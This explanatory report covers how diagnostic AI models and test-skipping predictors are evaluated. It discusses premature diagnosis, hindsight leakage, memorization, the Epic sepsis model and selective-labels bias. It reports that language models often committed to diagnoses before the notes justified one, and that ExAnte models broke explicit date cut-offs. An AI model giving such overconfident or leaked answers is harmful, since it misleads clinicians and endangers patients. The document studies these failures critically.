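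When other instructions allowed the models to ask for more information or decline to diagnose, premature diagnoses became much rarer and on-time ones more common, but many patients were left undiagnosed. The same trade-off appeared when the models read complete notes. Most models diagnosed more than 60% of the patients for whom the psychiatrists considered even the full note insufficient. Mistral 3.1 did so less often, but it declined to diagnose nearly 60% of the patients whose notes were sufficient. Presacan and colleagues did not investigate why the models committed early. One possible cause is training that suppresses expressions of doubt, as self-distillation can.

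On-time diagnoses were more accurate than premature ones. This doesn't prove that waiting helped, because the comparison involves different patients, and a case that is clear from the first section may be easier. A comparison on the same notes is more convincing. Models were less accurate when they received the sections one at a time and could stop early than when they read the whole note.

The psychiatrists had read each note to the end before marking the earliest section sufficient for a diagnosis. Presacan and colleagues acknowledge that this could make early sections look more conclusive than they were. If it did, the benchmark would be too lenient, and some diagnoses it counts as on time would be premature.

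In April 2026, the hospital group Mass General Brigham published a stepwise evaluation that found a similar weakness at the start of a case. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, the evaluation covered 21 models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on 29 standard cases. All of them gave the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses. Doctors use that list to decide which test to order. On a combined score for five stages of reasoning, the models ranged from 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 78% for GPT-5 and Grok 4.

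The most recent models with results of this kind include GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from Ling's study. Developers have since released stronger models, which may perform better than the scores above suggest.

### What more tests buy

Safe-Psych releases the next section regardless of what the model asks for, whereas the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark requires the model to choose its questions and tests. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced this benchmark, which is built from 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model starts with two or three sentences about the patient. A second model, the gatekeeper, has the complete case and releases a finding only in response to a specific request. The benchmark charges $300 for each visit to a doctor and takes test prices from an American hospital group's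 price list.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors (56 cases) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 as a panel, low-cost setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 as a panel, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several o3 panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

In the panel, which Nori and colleagues call MAI-DxO, one model plays five roles. The first keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, the second picks the tests that best distinguish between them, and the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth tracks the cost, and the fifth checks the requests for errors. On its own, o3 tended to order reasonable tests for the diagnoses it was considering, without weighing the information each result would add against its price.

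One patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked whether the patient had swallowed sanitiser, confirmed it with a blood test, and reached the right diagnosis for $795. The panel still gathered evidence, but a cheap question replaced expensive tests. Among single models, the cheaper ones were generally less accurate, partly because they considered fewer diagnoses and so never ordered the deciding test.

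The doctors' 19.9% isn't a fair measure of medical practice because they were generalists working on cases chosen for their difficulty, and they couldn't look anything up or consult a colleague. The benchmark also contains no healthy patients, so it can't measure how often a model would order unnecessary tests for healthy people.

Some hindsight may remain too. Each opening description comes from a case that its authors already understood. One describes a man in Argentina with fever, low oxygen and shadows on his lungs, and includes only one of the dozens of blood values that a hospital would measure. The gatekeeper has access to the final diagnosis and generates results for tests missing from the published case. Doctors who reviewed 508 of its responses flagged eight and agreed that none had leaked the diagnosis. Reviewers can catch open hints this way, but would probably miss the tidier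 results that HindAudit found in other simulators.

Later studies tried the panel on other cases, where it looked less economical. *GraphDx* (2026), a July study of a competing method, ran the panel with DeepSeek-V3 on MIMIC-IV cases. The panel spent an average of $1,497 per case, compared with $340 for the new method. *CDPR* (2026) likewise found that deliberation among several models raises costs, because each round tends to add tests that confirm what the earlier ones suggested. It instead trained a single 4-billion-parameter model to choose examinations. This model had the best average accuracy and the lowest average cost over three sets of cases. On the hardest set, however, it was right in 30.1% of cases, while a larger model that ordered more tests was right in 34.2%.

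Using hospital records brings back the earlier problems. *Safe to Stop?* (2026) describes a stepwise benchmark of 1,834 MIMIC-IV patients with abdominal pain and warns that most of its test results have no reliable time. If a model requests a test that the hospital didn't do, the request still counts against the model, and the only response is that no result exists. The opening description includes the history of the present illness, which somebody must have written up later, and this kind of text raised scores most in HindAudit.

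### What the model already remembers

Filtering a record can't remove what a model learned in training. Suppose an evaluator reconstructs the case of a patient who arrived with fever and pneumonia in January 2020, showing the model only what the doctors could see at each moment. A model trained on later text may still suspect Covid-19 immediately and recommend a test that hardly any hospital had. Its advice would look far better than the doctors', but it would depend on later information just as much as if the chart had included the test result.

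*ExAnte*, a 2025 benchmark, sets a cut-off date and requires a model to answer as if nothing later were known, in tasks such as predicting share prices, events recorded in Wikipedia and scientific publications. Its leakage rate reflects how much the answers rely on events after the cut-off. Models often failed to keep to the date even when the instructions stated it explicitly. A measure like this is most useful when the later fact appears in the answer. Leakage is harder to detect when a model names no later event but gives a suspiciously high probability to what happened.

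A safer test uses only cases that became public after the model's training text ends, as in the forecasting study by Turtel and colleagues. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent cases in their benchmark, most of them published after the models' training cut-off dates. The models did about as well on these as on the older cases, or slightly better, so memorization probably doesn't explain their high scores.

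The comparison can mislead if the old and new cases differ in difficulty, because easier new cases could hide an effect of memory. An evaluator can check for this by testing an older model whose training text ends before both sets of cases. For example, the newer model might get 80% of the old cases right and 70% of the new ones, while the older model gets 60% and 58%. The new cases would then seem to be about 2 points harder, which leaves roughly 8 points of the newer model's 10-point drop that memory could explain.

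Evaluators also have to wait for enough new cases to appear after each model's cut-off date, and the next model's training text may include those cases.

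## When is advice to skip a test sound?

Doctors order many tests that don't change treatment. *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values* (Mamandipoor, Krause and colleagues, 2026) reports that several studies suggest up to half of routinely ordered laboratory tests have normal results, and that repeated blood samples can cause anaemia and infection. A normal result can still be useful, but a patient loses nothing by skipping a test that couldn't have changed the treatment.

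A model can give sound advice to skip a test under three conditions. It must predict from what people knew before the test, its inputs must still exist once people stop investigating, and the developer must know what happened to patients who went untested.

### Predictions made before the test

The most detailed evidence on needless tests concerns heart attacks. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) examined 246,265 emergency visits to a large teaching hospital between 2010 and 2015 to find out whether doctors had tested the right patients for new blockages in the heart's arteries. The tests were a stress test, which monitors the heart during exertion, and catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries. Doctors used one or both after 2.9% of visits. Of the tested patients, 14.6% then had open-heart surgery or received a stent,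 a tube that holds an artery open.

Some of the other 85% of tests were still worth doing, because nobody knew in advance which patients would need treatment. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore asked how many of these results a model could have predicted. They gave it 16,405 facts available when the patient reached the triage desk, including age, main symptom, and diagnoses and laboratory results from the previous two years. They left out doctors' notes, which doctors may finish after the visit, and everything staff measured during the visit. This gave the model less information than the doctor had, since the doctor could also see the patient and an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

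The researchers trained the model on three quarters of the patients and evaluated it on the rest. In the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, 1% needed treatment, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. The cost of saving a year of life varied just as widely:

| Tested patients, by predicted risk | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $1,352,466 |
| Second-lowest fifth | $318,603 |
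| Highest fifth | $46,017 |

The hospital could have dropped 62.4% of the tests under a common spending limit of $150,000 per year of life gained. The researchers avoided relying on hindsight by averaging the results over patients with similar predicted risk on arrival. Doctors had also chosen these patients using everything they could see, so the 1% figure already reflects their unrecorded impressions.

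The costs depend on some assumptions. Mullainathan and Obermeyer assume that a stent reduces the harm from a blockage by a quarter, although they report similar results over a wide range of values. They also count only the benefit of the treatment that followed a test, leaving out the benefit of a negative result that let a doctor stop a drug or look for another cause. Some of the tests in the 62.4% may therefore have been worth doing.

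The researchers found a similar pattern in insurance records for 4.4 million visits by patients on Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people. By the same standard, 52.6% of the tests at those visits were needless. This estimate is rougher because the records contain no laboratory values or ECGs.

The study also suggests that a model could add to a doctor's judgment by using many weaker signs that doctors seem to neglect but that together carry a lot of information. A simple model with 49 inputs best matched the doctors' choices, while the best predictions of test results needed 224. Doctors weighted most of the 49 about right, but they gave too much weight to chest pain, the textbook symptom.

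Advice to skip routine blood tests is a more modest aim. CLN Stat's *New Handle on Test Overutilization* (2019) describes a study of hospital patients at Stanford, the University of Michigan and the University of California, San Francisco. For 12 tests, models predicted whether the result would be normal with an AUROC of at least 0.90. Over ten years, Stanford staff reordered one of the 20 most common tests within 24 hours on 792,397 occasions. Some of these repeats were unlikely to show anything new. Glycated haemoglobin, for example, reflects blood sugar over several months, so staff can question a repeat the next day without using a model.

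An AUROC of 0.90 doesn't show that a test is safe to skip. Suppose 50 of 1,000 results would be abnormal, and the hospital skips the 500 tests the model ranks as most likely to be normal. With typical scores, it would miss about 2 of the 50 abnormal results. That may be acceptable for a repeat sodium measurement, but it is harder to accept for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Both tests were among the 12. Advice to skip a test is sound if the remaining risk is too low to justify the test's price.

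A blood result is also easy to predict from another one taken minutes earlier. A model given the share of red cells in a sample can estimate the haemoglobin in that sample almost exactly, but by then the nurse has already drawn the blood. Mamandipoor and colleagues trained models to estimate 18 common blood values every hour in intensive care, and prevented this problem by excluding all 18 results from the hour being estimated and the hour before. They trained and evaluated the models on 65,707 stays from MIMIC-IV.

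The models had a lower average error than a simple rule that assumes the last measured value hasn't changed. Their error was 33% lower for values from blood-gas tests and 19% lower for those from the basic metabolic panel, which includes sodium and creatinine. For patients admitted in 2020 to 2022, after the training period, the reductions were 32% and 15%. The error hardly fell for calcium in the blood-gas tests or for total carbon dioxide.

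The cut-off is looser for other inputs, which the models receive in one-hour blocks up to and including the hour of the estimate. If a nurse gives a drug at 10:50 because of a result at 10:20, the drug could help the model estimate that result. The researchers say the estimates aren't meant to replace tests a patient needs, and that using them this way would first require validation in practice.

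Such use would also change the models' inputs. The models rely partly on blood results from two or more hours earlier, and in the training period staff typically measured each value every eight hours. If staff took fewer samples because they trusted the estimates, the latest measurement would be older, and the next estimate would probably be worse.

### Inputs that depend on suspicion

An order for a blood culture, which looks for bacteria in the blood, poses a more serious version of this problem. Like the scan order in the chest-pain example, it is available in time for a model to use but reflects a doctor's suspicion. A model that relies on the order can't help doctors decide whether they need the culture.

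Records of what staff do can be informative even without any findings. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models received only administrative data and data on the care team's activity, with no laboratory results, vital signs or notes. These models came close to the published accuracy of models that used full records.

The best-studied example is a sepsis prediction model from Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software. The early version of the Epic Sepsis Model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Its inputs include antibiotics, which doctors may give because they already suspect sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this version on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They took each patient's highest score before a cut-off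 time, then repeated this with earlier cut-offs. For the earliest, they ignored all scores after the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis).

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
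| Also before the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the earliest cut-off, about 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, roughly the same as among all patients (4.9%), so an alert at that stage gave the doctor almost no information. The drop matters in practice because one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria in 84.8% of sepsis cases. When Kamran and colleagues used only one kind of order as the cut-off, the AUROC fell most with blood cultures, to 0.53, and least with fluids, to 0.61.

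Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that some of the model's inputs reflect doctors' suspicion of sepsis, perhaps unintentionally. Co-author Donna Tjandra says in a university article, Smith's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, that evaluating a model on data from after doctors suspect sepsis can make it look strong without showing that it would help them. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, and reported benefits for patients.

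The drop from 0.62 to 0.47 doesn't directly measure how much the model relied on suspicion, because an earlier cut-off also leaves it with less data. Taking each patient's highest score can also distort the result. Half the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, while half of those without it stayed for more than 86 hours. A patient without sepsis could therefore have hundreds of chances to get a high score, compared with about 15 for a typical patient with sepsis. This may help explain why the AUROC fell below 0.5. Yang and colleagues also warn that moving the cut-off changes which patients and periods an evaluation covers.

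Epic released an updated model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the sepsis criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers also excluded scores after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. So the updated model was nearly as accurate without information from those orders. The early model did worse on the same patients, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 before they met the criteria.

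However, the updated model may still depend on other signs that clinicians suspect sepsis. Its inputs include drugs given and procedures done, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). A worried nurse may also check a patient more often before anyone orders a culture, and those extra checks would remain in the record even if the orders were removed from the inputs.

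The model can't advise a doctor to skip a complete blood count if it needs one to give a usable score. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, because early scores vary too much without one. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system.

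A sepsis alert can also come before the recorded onset but after the doctor already wants to treat. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, researchers showed 153 clinicians descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, the clinicians recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, which developers often use as a label. An alert three hours before that point would come, on average, four hours after these clinicians wanted to start treatment.

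A hospital could easily treat a low score from either Epic model as reassurance, though neither model advises doctors to skip tests. If doctors then ordered fewer cultures, a model that relied on those orders would give lower scores, which could seem to justify ordering even fewer. To prevent this, a developer can evaluate the model on scores from before anyone considered the test, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer did by stopping at triage. Yang and colleagues also suggest running a model silently, with its output hidden from staff, in the hospital that plans to use it. The developer then learns which inputs are available at each stage.

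### Patients whom nobody tested

Doctors choose whom to test, so a hospital's results may reveal little about untested patients. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists it among several ways a label can differ from what a decision-maker cares about.

Suppose that 1,000 patients with chest pain look identical in the record. Doctors can see that 200 of them are pale and sweating, but nobody writes this down. They test those 200 and find a blockage in 60. Of the 800 whom they don't test, 16 also have a blockage. A developer who doesn't know this might make either of two assumptions:

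| Assumption about the 800 untested patients | Estimated rate | Estimated missed blockages |
|---|---|---|
| They have the same rate as tested patients | 30% | 240 |
| No recorded blockage means no blockage | 0% | 0 |
| True figures | 2% | 16 |

Under the first assumption, a model would recommend hundreds of tests that the patients probably don't need. Under the second, the hospital would conclude that its doctors hadn't missed anyone.

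The sepsis evaluations have a similar weakness. Wong and colleagues count a patient as having a suspected infection only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected would therefore count as not having it, and a low score for that patient would look correct.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer ran into this problem when they looked for patients who should have had a test. Doctors tested only 38.3% of the group with the highest predicted risk. If the model's predictions were right, testing the untested high-risk patients would have found 2,738 blockages, ten times the 266 that doctors found in the evaluation data. The researchers considered this implausible. When they added ECGs for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients and for all of the highest-risk untested patients, so doctors had often had good reasons not to test.

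To find out whether doctors had still missed people, the researchers counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms, and later diagnoses of heart damage or blockages among untested patients over the next 30 days. The overall rate was 1.1%, below the 2% at which widely used rules recommend considering a test. But in the two groups with the highest predicted risk, which made up 0.9% of untested patients, the rates were 15.6% and 6.8%. The true rates may be higher, because the hospital's records would not include non-fatal events in patients who went elsewhere.

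The doctors seem to have overlooked the danger in at least some high-risk patients. Among those who had neither a test for blockage nor an ECG, 4.3% had one of these events within 30 days. If the doctors had seen the danger but thought these patients too frail for treatment, they would at least have ordered an ECG, which is cheap, harmless and routine for anyone with a suspected heart problem.

Comparing shifts is another way to learn about untested patients. Suppose a second shift sees 1,000 patients just like those in the example but tests 300 and finds 62 blockages. The extra 100 tests find 2 more blockages, a rate of 2%. This matches the true rate among the untested and is far below the 30% among patients the first shift tested. The comparison works because a patient's shift depends on when they arrived, not on the doctor's impression.

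Mullainathan and Obermeyer made this kind of comparison but measured later health instead of blockages found. They reasoned that the triage team affects whether a doctor orders a test, for instance by mentioning that a patient is sweating. Among first visits, a high-risk patient who arrived on a Monday evening had a 19.9% chance of a test during a shift in the highest-testing tenth and a 16.8% chance during one in the lowest. On average, patients who arrived during high-testing shifts did no better over the following year. For the fifth of patients with the highest predicted risk, however, the estimates imply that one-year mortality was 2.6 percentage points (34%) lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest-testing shifts.

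The hospital was therefore doing both too many tests and too few. The number of missing tests is uncertain. If only the highest-risk fifth of patients benefit from testing, then testing them on every shift as often as the highest-testing quarter of shifts did would add 15.6% to the hospital's current number of tests. If everyone whose predicted risk makes a test look cost-effective would benefit from one, the figure rises to 99.5%.

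The shift comparison assumes that different shifts see similar patients and affect their long-term health only through these tests. Age, sex, income and risk factors for heart disease were similar across shifts. The second assumption is harder to check, because a team that orders more tests may also differ in skill. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (2019), Chan, Gentzkow and Chuan Yu estimate that skill can explain 44% of the variation in radiologists' diagnostic decisions. They warn that studies that rely on which doctor a patient happened to get can be badly misleading if they ignore skill. In response to a similar concern, Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that if triage affected health in other ways, low-risk patients should have benefited too, but those patients did not. The comparison still provides no evidence about patients whom no shift would test.

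A general instruction to order fewer tests would not have solved the hospital's problem. In a 2021 version of the paper, Mullainathan and Obermeyer grouped shifts by their estimated tendency to test, which gives a wider range than the Monday figures, and compared which patients each group tested:

| Patients | Tested on low-testing shifts | Tested on high-testing shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest predicted risk | 0.4% | 3.0% |
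| Highest predicted risk | 5.8% | 32.3% |

On the low-testing shifts, doctors skipped needless and valuable tests in roughly equal proportion. To do better, a model has to identify which patients can skip a test, and doctors have to follow its advice for those patients without testing the others less.

### What a trial has to measure

None of the studies above had doctors follow a model's advice to skip a test. *AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support System for Enhanced Diabetes Diagnosis and Management* (2026) cites a randomised trial that comes close. In 2009, Kline, Zeitouni and colleagues published a trial of how computer-calculated pretest probability, the chance of disease before a test, affected safety and the use of resources in low-risk patients with chest pain. Measuring safety matters because a model that advised against every test would always score best in a trial that counted only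 the tests saved.

The most obvious danger of skipping a test is missing a case. Researchers have to follow up every patient in the same way, including those who later go to another hospital, or the patients who skipped the test will seem healthier than they are. They also need to study many patients. If 300 patients skip a scan and none turns out to have a clot, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, since a 1% rate would produce no cases among 300 patients about 5% of the time.

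Delays can harm patients even when doctors eventually find every case. Suppose a doctor follows advice to skip a scan at 9:00, then becomes worried and orders it at 15:00. A count of missed diagnoses would not include this case, although the patient waited six hours longer for treatment. The trial should compare the time from arrival to treatment among patients who have the disease. For sepsis, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality.

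Some skipped tests are only delayed or replaced by others. A patient who goes home without a scan may return two days later and have one, or a doctor may order several blood tests instead. Researchers should therefore count all tests over a fixed period, such as 30 days, at every hospital the patient visits.

A model that reassures doctors about some patients will usually worry them about others, so the trial must also measure harm from false alarms. When Wong and colleagues set the updated Epic model to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. If every score above the threshold counted as an alert, staff would have to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within four hours. Each false alarm can lead to more blood samples or unnecessary antibiotics, and staff who see too many may stop responding. Wong and colleagues recommend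 muting repeat alerts, and simulated muting them for eight hours after each alert.

If the trial succeeds and the hospital adopts the advice, the selective labels problem returns, because patients who skip the test have no results. The hospital could keep testing a random sample of these patients. Suppose the model advises against 5,000 scans in a year, and the hospital does a random 500 of them anyway and finds 3 clots. The best estimate is then 27 clots among the other 4,500 patients, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 80. A larger sample would narrow this range but require more scans. Doctors could agree to random testing only for patients whose risk is so close to the threshold that they would lose little whether or not they were scanned.
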